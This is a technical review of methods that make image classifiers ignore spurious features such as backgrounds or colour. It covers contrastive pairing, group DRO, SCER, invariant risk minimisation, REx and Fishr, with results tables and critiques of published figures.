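Zhang and colleagues tested training for alignment alone by replacing the contrastive loss with the alignment loss and keeping the cross-entropy term. On Waterbirds, the alignment loss was almost two thirds lower than with the normal method, but worst-group accuracy was 82.3% instead of 88.5%. (The paper prints 82.3% as the average and 88.9% as the worst group, but worst-group accuracy can't exceed the average, so the two columns are presumably swapped.) A linear classifier could still predict the background from these embeddings. Training had probably drawn all the embeddings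 closer together, including those of different classes. The negatives in the contrastive loss prevent this.

### Results on three datasets

These are worst-group accuracies, with the standard deviation over three seeds in brackets:

| Method | Five-colour digits | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% (0.0) | 62.6% (0.3) | 47.7% (2.1) |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5% (2.4) | 83.8% (1.2) | 81.5% (1.7) |
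| Correct-N-Contrast | 77.4% (3.0) | 88.5% (0.3) | 88.8% (0.9) |
| Correct-N-Contrast, true attribute labels | 80.6% (2.8) | 90.1% (0.2) | 89.2% (1.0) |
| Group DRO | 78.5% (4.5) | 89.9% (0.6) | 88.9% (1.3) |

Correct-N-Contrast clearly beats Just Train Twice on CelebA. On the five-colour digits, its 2.9-point lead could be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. A method that clusters the first network's embeddings and then runs group DRO on the clusters got 76.4% on the digits, which is even closer to Correct-N-Contrast's result.

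Correct-N-Contrast's lead on Waterbirds depends on the baseline figure for Just Train Twice. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) quotes the originally published 86.7%, which reduces the lead from 4.7 points to 1.8. Izmailov and colleagues found that an ERM encoder with a refitted last layer does about as well on both photo datasets, so the scores in the table are not proof of better features.

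With true attribute labels, Correct-N-Contrast and group DRO perform about equally well on all three datasets. The paper reports an average advantage of 0.9 points for Correct-N-Contrast, but most of it comes from the digits dataset, where group DRO varied by 4.5 points between seeds. A developer who has group labels therefore gains little from the contrastive loss, and training takes longer. On a single Tesla P100, the second stage took 1.8 hours for Waterbirds and 32 hours for CelebA.

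### What the choice of pairs contributes

Zhang and colleagues then kept the contrastive loss and changed only the rule for drawing pairs. The column for background information gives the estimated mutual information between the embedding and the background:

| Rule for drawing pairs | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Alignment loss | Background information | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
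| Class only | 96.8% | 62.3% (2.2) | 0.69 | 0.484 | 61.5% (2.0) |
| Normal positives, negatives from any other class image | 95.6% | 82.2% (1.0) | 0.62 | 0.160 | 79.2% (0.4) |
| Normal positives, negatives with the same prediction and any class | 93.6% | 86.1% (0.5) | 0.67 | 0.016 | 75.0% (5.9) |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 90.9% | 88.5% (0.3) | 0.60 | 0.002 | 88.8% (0.9) |

Pairing by class alone gives the best average accuracy on Waterbirds but does no better than ERM on the worst group. Changing only the positives raises worst-group accuracy by 20 points, and choosing the negatives as well adds another 6. On CelebA, the negatives matter more, accounting for almost 10 of the 27 points gained.

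Background information ranks the four rules correctly by worst-group accuracy, but the alignment loss does not. On Waterbirds, the third rule has a higher alignment loss than the second, yet its worst-group accuracy is 4 points higher. Background information is a fair measure here because the backgrounds in the test set are balanced within each type of bird.

The pairs also help a method that uses no contrastive loss. Predictive Group Invariance penalises a network when its output probabilities for images of one class differ between inferred groups. Zhang and colleagues could not get its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds above 51.0% with ordinary shuffled batches, but they report 79.5% after filling the batches with anchors, positives and negatives chosen almost as in Correct-N-Contrast. Only 240 of the 4,795 images show birds on untypical backgrounds, so a random batch contains few pairs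 that any such penalty can use.

Pairs must also share a class. Zhang and colleagues tried domain-adversarial training, which makes the embeddings of two sets of images indistinguishable without regard to class. When they split the images by inferred background, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 37.4%, far below ERM's. This makes sense because most birds on water are waterbirds, so an encoder can't make the water and land images indistinguishable as a whole without also removing information about the type of bird.

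### How many wrong guesses are too many

To test the effect of bad guesses, Zhang and colleagues started from the true colours of the five-colour digits and replaced a share of them at random:

| Share of guesses randomised | Just Train Twice, worst group | Correct-N-Contrast, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.4% (2.3) | 80.6% (2.8) |
| 1% | 70.2% (4.7) | 76.5% (4.1) |
| 10% | 53.8% (6.0) | 61.3% (6.0) |
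| 25% | 43.6% (7.3) | 53.2% (7.0) |

Correct-N-Contrast is ahead in every row, though with three seeds none of the four gaps is clearly larger than the noise. Both methods lose a lot of accuracy because few of the pairs still differ in colour. If the replacement colours are drawn evenly from all five, randomising a quarter of the guesses gives about 9,600 ordinary digits a wrong guessed colour, compared with about 240 real exceptions. Roughly 98% of the positives for an ordinary anchor then have the anchor's own colour, which is nearly the same as pairing by class.

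The harm from wrong guesses therefore depends on how many there are compared with the number of real exceptions. On CelebA, the first network guessed gender wrongly for 16% of the images, yet using the true labels instead raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.4 points. Dark-haired men and women are both very common, so most of the pairs within the dark-haired class were still correct. On Waterbirds, about 250 guesses were wrong, slightly more than the number of birds on untypical backgrounds, and using the true labels raised worst-group accuracy by 1.6 points.

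A developer can check this before the slow second stage by using attribute labels on the validation images to measure how often the first network's guesses are wrong within each class. The developer needs these labels anyway, because Zhang and colleagues use worst-group validation accuracy to choose all the settings.

### Making the pairs with an image generator

Recolouring a digit gives a perfect pair, but backgrounds used to be much harder to change. Image generators now make it possible to repaint the background. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, use the following procedure:

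1. Find the bird with an object detector and trace its outline with a segmentation model.
2. Have a diffusion model repaint everything outside the outline four times, as an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest floor.
3. Paste the original bird back in, and discard any image in which the detector no longer finds it.
4. Train the encoder with a self-supervised contrastive loss, where two versions of one bird are anchor and positive and the other images in the batch are negatives.
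5. Remove the projection head and train for six more epochs, first with balanced groups and then with group DRO.

Step 4 does not use the class labels. The encoder has to recognise the individual bird, and the background does not help because the generator selected it independently of the bird.

The method scored 92.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 95.4% on average. Group DRO on the same images without the contrastive stage scored 89.6% on the worst group, so contrasting the pairs added about 3 points. But in the same comparison, last-layer retraining scored 92.3% and a method that recombines parts of existing images scored 92.4%. All three methods' scores are within one standard deviation of each other. The lead was larger on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs in front of unfamiliar backgrounds. The method scored 81.7% (2.2) there, and the next best scored 78.3% (1.6).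 On a third dataset, with foxes and wolves, it tied with last-layer retraining.

The group sizes in the paper don't seem to match its labelling method. According to the text, a repainted image takes its background label from the prompt, so the smallest training group, waterbirds on land, should have grown from 56 images to about 2,200. The paper lists 280, and every other group is also exactly five times its original size, as would happen if each copy kept the background label of its source image. If the experiments used those labels, group DRO treated many birds on painted oceans as birds on land, and correct labels might improve the result.

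Yadav and colleagues say the main limitation is the quality and variety of the generated images. The detector also has to recognise the object, which is easy for birds but much harder for a faint shadow in an X-ray.

### Weighted pairs in medical images

Hospitals often have several scans of the same patient, which make better pairs than generated ones. For example, one X-ray may show a collapsed lung before doctors insert a chest tube, and another may show it afterwards. Both scans show the same disease and anatomy, but only the second shows the tube, which a classifier might learn to use as a shortcut.

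SpurCon, the method of Nadir and colleagues, gives such pairs the most weight. It splits an anchor's positives into three sets:

| Set | Same class | Same patient | Same spurious attribute | Weight $\alpha_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P_1$ | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| $P_2$ | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| $P_3$ | yes | no | either | 1 |

The loss for anchor $i$ is a weighted sum over the sets,

$$\ell_i = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k(i)|} \sum_{p \in P_k(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_p/t)}{\sum_{a \ne i} \exp(z_i^\top z_a/t)}$$

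Because the formula divides by the size of each set, a single scan in $P_1$ can count as much as hundreds in $P_3$.

To produce the attribute labels, an expert annotates 10 images per group, and the program averages the embeddings of the annotated images for each attribute value. Every other image gets the value whose average is most similar to its embedding. The encoder is pretrained and frozen, so only a small network on top of it and then a logistic regression need training.

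On the synthetic images with one or two holes, where the background is the shortcut and the object's colour stands in for the patient, class-only pairing reached 61.2% worst-group accuracy. Splitting the positives into three sets with equal weights gave 60.3%. Giving $P_1$ alone a higher weight raised this to 78.5%, and the full ordering of weights gave 80.7%, a difference within the noise. Nearly all the gain therefore comes from pairs that differ in the shortcut. This test used the true attribute labels.

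The comparison on real images exaggerates SpurCon's advantage over earlier methods. For collapsed lungs in the CheXpert X-rays, with support devices such as tubes as the spurious attribute, SpurCon scored 73.0% on the worst group, and three earlier methods scored between 50.8% and 58.6%. But those methods used encoders trained on everyday photographs, while SpurCon's was trained on medical images. A plain logistic regression on the same medical embeddings, with the groups reweighted according to the estimated labels, reached 71.0%.

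For skin cancer, where a ruler in the photograph is the shortcut, the same comparison was 65.0% (3.8) against 58.6%. One of the four test groups has only 27 images, so a single photograph changes its accuracy by 3.7 points. When Nadir and colleagues corrupted 20% of the estimated attribute labels, SpurCon fell to 54.7%, below the logistic regression with uncorrupted labels. Corrupting 20% of the expert's annotations did less harm (58.9%), presumably because averaging the embeddings reduces the effect of the mistakes.

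### Adapters on frozen models

Retraining a large pretrained model is expensive, and some developers have access only to its embeddings, not its parameters. Zhang and Ré therefore leave the model frozen and train an adapter, a two-layer network that transforms its embeddings. Their main example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. In zero-shot classification, CLIP classifies an image without further training by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "photo of a waterbird".

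The contrastive adapter takes its pairs from the errors of this zero-shot classifier. The anchors are images that CLIP gets wrong, the positives are images of the same class that it gets right, and the negatives are the anchor's nearest neighbours from other classes. CLIP has not been fitted to the labels of the dataset, so there is no first network to train and regularise. These are worst-group accuracies with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP:

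| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6% | 74.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Linear classifier on the embeddings | 7.9% | 11.9% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.8% | 36.1% | 70.7% | 68.8% |
| Contrastive loss, pairs not based on errors | 75.2% | 51.4% | 67.4% | 66.9% |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7% | 90.0% | 62.0% | 60.7% |

Choosing pairs by CLIP's errors helps a great deal on Waterbirds and CelebA but hurts on Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02. Living-17 classes combine several kinds of animal in nearly equal numbers, such as gibbons and gorillas in the ape class, and CIFAR-10.02 mixes photographs from two sources. Neither dataset has a shortcut like the background in Waterbirds, so the pairs have no false cue to cancel, and restricting training to hard cases wastes the rest of the data. On CelebA, an ordinary adapter trained on the same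 hard cases without the contrastive loss reached 84.5%, so the selection of images accounts for most of the gain.

An adapter has about 1% as many parameters as a ResNet-50, and Zhang and Ré found that it needs less data. With 100 training images from Waterbirds, one of which showed a waterbird on land, its worst-group accuracy was 42.6 points higher than a fully trained ResNet-50's. CLIP's much larger pretraining set must account for part of this. The results may also be hard to reproduce. Nadir and colleagues got 77.7% (4.8) from contrastive adapters on Waterbirds, whereas Zhang and Ré reported 83.7% and 86.9% for two versions of CLIP.

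### Group means instead of pairs

SCER, the method of Park and colleagues, needs group labels but no pairs. It adds a penalty to group DRO that depends only on the average embedding $\mu_{y,a}$ of each group. In the digit task, the difference between the averages of red 2s and green 2s gives a direction in which colour changes with the class fixed, while the difference between red 2s and red 7s gives one in which the class changes with colour fixed. Averaging such differences over classes and colours gives a spurious direction $\Delta_s$ and a core direction $\Delta_c$, respectively.

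The penalty measures how strongly the last layer uses each direction. If $w$ is a weight vector of that layer and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the embeddings, then

$$s = \frac{w^\top \Delta_s}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}, \qquad c = \frac{w^\top \Delta_c}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}$$

are the changes in the score when colour or class changes, in standard deviations of the score. SCER averages both over the classes' weight vectors and minimises

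$$L = L_{\text{DRO}} + \lambda_s\, s - \lambda_c\, c$$

Park and colleagues justify this with a formula for the worst-group error. They assume that the embeddings in each group follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, and that the training data contain almost no exceptions to the colour rule. The error of a two-class linear classifier on those exceptions is then $\Phi\big((s-c)/2\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $c = 4$ and $s = 2$, the error is 16%. It falls to 2% if the classifier ignores colour, and rises to 84% if $s$ increases to 6.

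The step from this formula to the penalty is weakly justified for two classes. A two-class network's weight vectors tend to point in opposite directions, and if they are exact opposites, SCER's average over them is zero no matter how much the network uses colour. The penalty did improve results in practice, so either the vectors don't cancel completely or the code differs from the printed formula.

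The main test uses two-colour MNIST, where the flipped labels limit accuracy to about 75%. Park and colleagues varied the share of training digits whose colour agrees with the label:

| Colour agrees with label | Smallest training group | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3,002 | 30.9% (2.7) | 73.4% (0.1) | 73.1% (0.1) | 73.6% (0.2) |
| 90% | 1,469 | 7.8% (3.4) | 72.8% (0.2) | 72.7% (0.3) | 73.0% (0.1) |
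| 95% | 731 | 10.1% (4.5) | 70.7% (1.1) | 70.7% (0.2) | 72.8% (0.3) |
| 99% | 138 | 8.5% (5.0) | not reported | 38.7% (0.8) | 56.0% (2.2) |

At 80% and 90%, plain reweighting is practically as good as SCER. SCER gains 2 points at 95% and 17 points over group DRO at 99%, when the smallest group has only 138 digits. Resampling reached 45.4% at 99%, but with a standard deviation of 10 points. An average over 138 embeddings is fairly accurate, which may be why a penalty on group means still works when the losses of so few images are unreliable.

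Park and colleagues also removed one of the four groups from the training set. SCER scored 59.6% (1.0) on the worst group, group DRO 44.1% (6.2) and reweighting 10.0% (8.2). SCER can still estimate the spurious direction from the class that has both colours, and this helps the other class if colour shifts both classes' embeddings in the same way.

The paper reports that the penalty adds 2 points on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy is 91.4% with it and 89.0% without it. The 89.0% figure is identical, down to the standard deviation, to the group DRO result that Park and colleagues copied from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, so it probably does not come from the same code as the 91.4%. In a separate comparison with the better-tuned group DRO of Izmailov and colleagues, the gain was about 1 point on both Waterbirds and CelebA and 4.4 points on MultiNLI. A training step with the penalty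 takes only 8% longer than one with group DRO.

### Which method to try

The choice depends mostly on which labels and tools a developer has:

- If software can change the nuisance factor, as with colour and rotation, make the pairs that way. They are exact and need no group labels on the training images. For backgrounds, look through a sample of the repainted images before training on them.
- With group labels on all training images, start with a well-tuned group DRO. Correct-N-Contrast only ties with it. SCER is worth adding if the smallest group has fewer than a few hundred images or is missing.
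- With group labels on the validation images only, refit the last layer first, because it takes minutes. If that is not enough, try Correct-N-Contrast, provided that the first network's wrong guesses do not greatly outnumber the real exceptions.
- If an expert can annotate a few dozen images and a good encoder for the domain exists, estimate the remaining attribute labels from the embeddings and fit a reweighted logistic regression. SpurCon is the next step if there are several images of each patient or object.
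- If only the embeddings of a large model are available, train an ordinary adapter and a contrastive one. The contrastive one should win if there is a strong shortcut and lose if the groups are merely different kinds of the same thing.
- Without any group labels, annotate some validation images before choosing a method. All five methods here used such labels, true or estimated, to select their settings, and their published accuracies say little about how they would do without them.

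## Penalties that compare several training environments

A developer who can neither simulate nor label the nuisance factor may still have images from several hospitals, cameras or years. If a shortcut is stronger in some of these environments than in others, that variation can reveal it. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs from two countries, where cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% of those from the other. This difference can identify grass as the shortcut, because the link between a cow's shape and the label is the same in both countries. Shuffling the two collections together, a common practice, discards this information.

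### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for an embedding on which a single last layer is optimal in every environment. If $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $h$ the encoder and $w$ the last layer, the problem is

$$\min_{h,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ h) \ \text{ for every } e$$

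For the usual losses, the constraint means that images with the same embedding must have the same average label in every environment. An embedding that encodes only colour violates the constraint, because red matches its usual label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. An encoder that gives all images the same embedding can satisfy the constraint, but its high loss rules it out.

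Each constraint contains an optimisation of its own, which makes the exact problem very hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, folds the last layer into the network and checks only whether rescaling the scores would help. It multiplies every score by a number $w$, fixed at 1, and penalises the slope of the loss at that point:

$$\min_\theta \sum_e \left[ R_e(f_\theta) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w f_\theta)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

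If the slope in some environment is not zero, a different last layer would do better there.

### Why a colour rule violates the penalty

In the training environments of two-colour MNIST, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. Write the label as $y = \pm 1$ and the colour as $r = \pm 1$, with $r = y$ when they agree. A network that uses only colour has the score $cr$, where $c$ is its confidence. With the squared loss $\tfrac12(wcr - y)^2$, the slope at $w = 1$ is

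$$c^2 - c\,\mathbb{E}_e[ry]$$

The average of $ry$ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the first environment and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the second. The slope is therefore zero at $c = 0.6$ in one and at $c = 0.8$ in the other, and no single confidence suits both. For shape the average is 0.5 in both, so $c = 0.5$ works everywhere:

| Rule | Slope, 80% environment | Slope, 90% environment | Loss, 80% environment | Loss, 90% environment |
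|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, $c = 0.7$ | +0.07 | −0.07 | 0.325 | 0.185 |
| Shape, $c = 0.5$ | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Among colour rules, ERM would choose $c = 0.7$, because the two environments' slopes cancel when the losses are added. IRMv1 squares the slopes before adding them, so they can't cancel. But the resulting penalty is only 2 × 0.07² = 0.0098, while the shape rule's total loss is 0.24 higher, so the shape rule has the lower IRMv1 objective only if $\lambda$ is above about 25. With more similar environments, such as 84% and 86%, $\lambda$ would have to be about 25 times larger than that.

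### Results on Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on these two environments and tested them where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The figures are average accuracies over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% (0.2) | 17.1% (0.6) |
| IRM | 70.8% (0.9) | 66.9% (2.5) |
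| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% (0.2) | 73.0% (0.4) |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

Without any colour labels, IRM removed most, but not all, of the network's dependence on colour. If the network does equally well on training and test images of the same kind, its training and test scores imply an accuracy of about 72% where colour agrees with the label and 66% where it doesn't. Worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by label and colour, was therefore probably at most 66%.

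Arjovsky and colleagues' comparison of IRM with ERM favours IRM. They chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment and ERM's arbitrarily, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* In DomainBed, where settings can be chosen using the training environments alone, IRM and ERM both average about 52% accuracy on Colored MNIST.

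### Comparing losses

The table of slopes suggests a simpler test. The colour rule has different losses in the two environments and the shape rule has equal ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) therefore penalises the variance of the losses, a method known as REx:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_e R_e(f_\theta) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m)$$

The argument for equal losses is that a fixed rule's error rate changes linearly with the share of images on which colour agrees with the label. The error rates at shares of 80% and 90% therefore determine the error rate at 10%, even though 10% is far outside that range. Because 10 = 8 × 80 − 7 × 90, the colour rule, with error rates of 20% and 10%, has an error rate of 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90% at the 10% share. A rule with a 25% error rate in both training environments has a 25% error rate at every share.

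Group DRO can't learn to ignore colour if its only groups are the two training environments. It minimises the worst-case loss over mixtures of them, and colour predicts the label better than shape does in every such mixture. It scored 22.3% (4.6) in the test environment, while REx scored 68.7% (0.9) with the settings tuned for IRM. Group DRO does much better when images are grouped by both label and colour, but that requires colour labels.

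The extrapolation argument leads to an objective that minimises the worst extrapolated loss. This objective scored 66.1% (1.5). The variance penalty is a simpler substitute that proved more stable, but *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) points out that it doesn't follow directly from the argument.

REx has trouble when one environment is harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, such as noisier labels. To equalize the losses, the network must then do worse on the easier environment. In regression tasks with this property, IRM did well and REx poorly. REx did better when the environments also differed in how common each class, digit or shade was. Both methods were sensitive to their settings. In a random search over 340 combinations of settings under strong imbalance, IRM never did better than guessing, and REx did so in 2% to 24% of trials.

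### Comparing gradients

Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, compare how the gradients vary within each environment. The gradient of one image's loss shows how that image would change each of the network's parameters. If $v_e$ lists the variance of each gradient component over the images in environment $e$, and $\bar v$ is the mean of these lists, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e} \lVert v_e - \bar v \rVert^2$$

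Images with large losses tend to have large gradients, so matching the gradient variances also brings the losses closer together. The penalty also matches how sharply the loss curves around the final parameters, so that a small change in the network has similar effects in all environments. Applying the penalty only to the last layer of a ResNet-50 added 3% to 7% to the training time.

Ramé and colleagues reran the Colored MNIST test with the settings tuned for IRM. They also tested each network on greyscale versions of the test digits:

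| Method | Training environments | Test environment | Greyscale test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% (0.2) | 14.0% (0.7) | 71.0% (0.7) |
| IRM | 71.0% (0.5) | 65.6% (1.8) | 66.1% (0.2) |
| REx | 71.7% (1.5) | 67.2% (1.5) | 68.6% (2.2) |
| Fishr, all parameters | 69.6% (0.9) | 71.2% (1.1) | 70.2% (0.7) |
| Fishr, encoder only | 65.6% (1.3) | 73.8% (1.0) | 70.0% (0.9) |

The encoder-only version has the best test score, but it isn't the most invariant. A network that ignored colour would score the same in the training and test environments, and this one scores 8 points higher in the test environment, where colour is misleading. It has apparently learned to treat colour as evidence for the opposite label. By the same estimate as for IRM, its accuracy is about 75% where colour disagrees with the label and 64% where it agrees. Fishr on all parameters is the better result, because its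 training and test scores differ by only 2 points.

The ERM network did as well as any of the others on greyscale digits. It had learned the shapes but gave colour more weight, which fits what Izmailov and colleagues found on Waterbirds and CelebA. Software can remove this shortcut, and converting the images to greyscale would therefore have worked as well as any penalty here.

On DomainBed's five photographic datasets, Fishr beat ERM by 0.2 to 1.8 points when both could use the test environment to choose their settings.

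### Inferring the environments

Many datasets come without a division into environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, construct one from the mistakes of a first model:

1. Train a reference model with ERM and freeze it.
2. Give each training image a probability of belonging to environment 1 or 2, and adjust these probabilities to make the IRM penalty of the reference model as large as possible.
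3. Train a new network on the two environments with IRM or group DRO.

If the reference model relies only on colour, the best split puts all images whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour is then right 100% of the time in the first and 0% in the second, a much stronger contrast than the original 90% and 80%. Creager and colleagues report that IRM did better on Colored MNIST with inferred environments than with the original ones. The improvement may be small, since *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) gives a test accuracy of 68.0% (3.0) for IRM with inferred environments, against 66.9% (2.5) in the original experiment. On Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 18% compared with ERM.

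Like Just Train Twice and Correct-N-Contrast, this approach only works if the first model relies on the shortcut. If the first model relied on shape instead, the split would separate images by whether their shape fits the label, and the second network would learn to ignore shape.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that, without a division into environments, no method can learn the invariant features unless the developer adds outside information or a built-in preference for some features. Pooled data show that colour and shape both predict the label, but not which link would change in another environment. Creager and colleagues assume, in effect, that the link ERM relies on most is the unstable one. This is often true, but the developer should check it on a few labelled images.

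### A predictor that passes the test and still uses colour

Kamath and colleagues found that the IRMv1 penalty can be zero for a network that relies on colour. Their example reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. The shape bit disagrees with the label for 10% of images. The colour bit disagrees for a share $\beta$ of images, which is 20% in one training environment and 25% in the other.

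Suppose the network always predicts the label that the shape indicates, with confidence $a$ if the colour agrees with the shape and $b$ if it conflicts. With squared loss, the slope in an environment is zero if

$$(0.9 - 0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1 + 0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9 - \beta)\,a + (\beta - 0.1)\,b$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so if the equation holds for two values of $\beta$, it holds for all of them. Further environments of this kind add no constraint. Comparing the terms in $\beta$ gives

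$$(a - b)(a + b - 1.25) = 0$$

One solution is $a = b = 0.8$, the rule that ignores colour. Another is $a = 0.956$ and $b = 0.294$, a rule whose confidence drops sharply when the colour conflicts with the shape. IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ yields the second solution because it has a lower training loss.

The second rule isn't invariant in the original sense. When shape and colour conflict, the label matches the shape 38% of the time in the first environment and 50% in the second, so no single predicted probability can be correct in both. The network is underconfident on these images and slightly overconfident on the more common images where shape and colour agree. Because IRMv1 rescales all scores by one common factor, the two errors cancel.

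In an environment where colour is wrong 90% of the time, the loss is 0.18 for the rule that ignores colour, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the IRMv1 solution. All three rules predict the same classes, so all are right 90% of the time, and the counterexample matters mainly to people who use the network's confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on digits with these proportions, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. The example shows that a network can have zero penalty without being invariant, but it isn't evidence that IRMv1 usually does worse than ERM.

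A second objection is that the strict version of the constraint can fail on finite data. When shape predicts the label incorrectly 25% of the time, and colour does so 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in three environments, the strict version finds the rule that ignores colour. Kamath and colleagues then changed these percentages by half a percentage point or less, as sampling might, and the only rule that still satisfied the constraint gave every image a score of zero. A moderate $\lambda$ avoids this, but there is no established way to choose it.

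### Too few environments, or too similar

If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in both environments, no penalty that compares them can detect that colour is a shortcut. Splitting one dataset at random causes the same problem, because both halves have the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting by an arbitrary variable can also fail, since the split may create new correlations and destroy the stable one.

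The number of environments also matters. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a linear model with unlimited data in each environment. IRM finds the ideal predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of spurious features. Otherwise its solution relies on spurious features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower loss than the ideal one. Two environments are enough for a single red-green feature, but backgrounds that vary in 20 independent ways would need 21.

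For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that has almost no penalty and behaves ideally near the training environments, but acts like an ERM network farther away. Its accuracy is close to zero where the correlation is reversed. The same result holds for REx and similar methods. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the network can identify which one an image comes from. Hospitals with different scanners plausibly meet this condition, but Colored MNIST doesn't, because both of its environments contain every combination of shape and colour.

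Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how different the environments are. Their diversity $\gamma$ is roughly the largest difference between environments in the average value of any spurious feature, among images with the same core features. In a linear model with $d$ features, of which $k$ dimensions are core, the number of images needed per environment is proportional to

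$$\frac{k(d-k)}{m\,\gamma^2}$$

where $m$ is the number of environments. Halving the diversity quadruples the number of images. The formula assumes that the environments differ in every spurious direction, so it also needs more environments than spurious dimensions.

For real data, Zhou and colleagues suggest training an ERM network first and computing the correlation of each embedding coordinate with the label in each environment. They then take the difference between each coordinate's highest and lowest correlation across environments, and use the median difference as the diversity estimate. If it is small, they recommend collecting images from different environments instead of more images from the same ones. The median can miss a shortcut that affects only a few coordinates, so the largest differences are worth checking too.

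Zhou and colleagues also prove that removing a shortcut can be computationally infeasible even with enough data. They construct datasets with only two environments where an exhaustive search finds the invariant feature from a moderate number of examples, but takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm that succeeded on these datasets could also find the few inputs that predict a label among many that don't, a sparse recovery problem they assume to be computationally hard.

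This result depends on that assumption and concerns a worst case. The difficulty also comes from the core feature, which is hidden among many irrelevant inputs. The shortcut is one extra input whose link to the label visibly differs between environments. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about digits, whose shapes a small network learns easily.

Their Colored MNIST experiment is a test of sample size. These are average accuracies on shifted test data over five seeds, with a diversity of 0.4:

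| Training images | ERM | IRM | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% (2.5) | 72.0% (2.2) | 82.0% (1.2) |
| 2,000 | 90.0% (1.2) | 91.0% (0.9) | 93.0% (0.8) |

IRM's lead over ERM is 3 points with 500 images and 1 point with 2,000, and neither is much larger than the noise. The greyscale accuracies are above 75%, so this version can't have the original's flipped labels, and the two tables are not comparable. ERM reaches 90% here, so IRM has little room to improve on it.

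Zhou and colleagues also report that worst-group accuracy rises with diversity. They measure diversity by $\gamma$, the difference between the environments in how often colour indicates the wrong class. With 2,000 images, accuracy rose from 54% to 76% for ERM and from 61% to 84% for IRM as $\gamma$ increased from 0 to 0.8. But if two equally large environments differ by 0.8, colour indicates the wrong class for 40% to 60% of the pooled images, so it is nearly useless as a shortcut even for ERM. IRM's lead was 7 points at zero diversity, where the environments provide no information about colour for its penalty to use, and 8 points at 0.8. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a weaker shortcut, and some of IRM's lead from an effect unrelated to invariance.

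### When to use environments instead of pairs

Arjovsky and colleagues describe IRM as a way to discover unknown invariances, whereas augmentation enforces known ones. This is the main reason to prefer IRM to contrastive pairs. A developer who knows that colour is the problem, and can change or label it, can use that knowledge directly with pairs or group DRO. Penalties across environments make sense when the shortcut is unknown, or known but unlabelled, and the images come from several sources in which its strength plausibly differs.

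Some recent studies construct their own training environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) does this for text classification by varying the strength of known shortcuts. This is a fair test of IRM, but a developer who can construct such environments already knows enough to balance the groups.

IRM doesn't help with rotation if the angle is unrelated to the label. The label probabilities for a given image are then the same in every environment, so a network can use the whole image, including its angle, and still satisfy IRM's constraint. Training on rotated copies of the images works better. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) includes a useful benchmark, Rotated-Colored MNIST, whose environments differ in both digit angle and how colour relates to the label.

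Whether IRM is useful also depends on where the labels come from. If people assign them by looking at the images, the core feature usually determines the label almost perfectly, and Arjovsky and colleagues expect ERM to do well given data from many environments. They expect IRM to be more useful when the label comes from another source, as when a classifier predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. A shortcut can then predict the label better than the core feature does, as in Colored MNIST.

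IRM also discards a feature that affects the label if the size of its effect varies between environments. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) tests this with a version of Colored MNIST in which colour directly influences the label, and argues for modelling the differences between environments to keep the useful information in colour.

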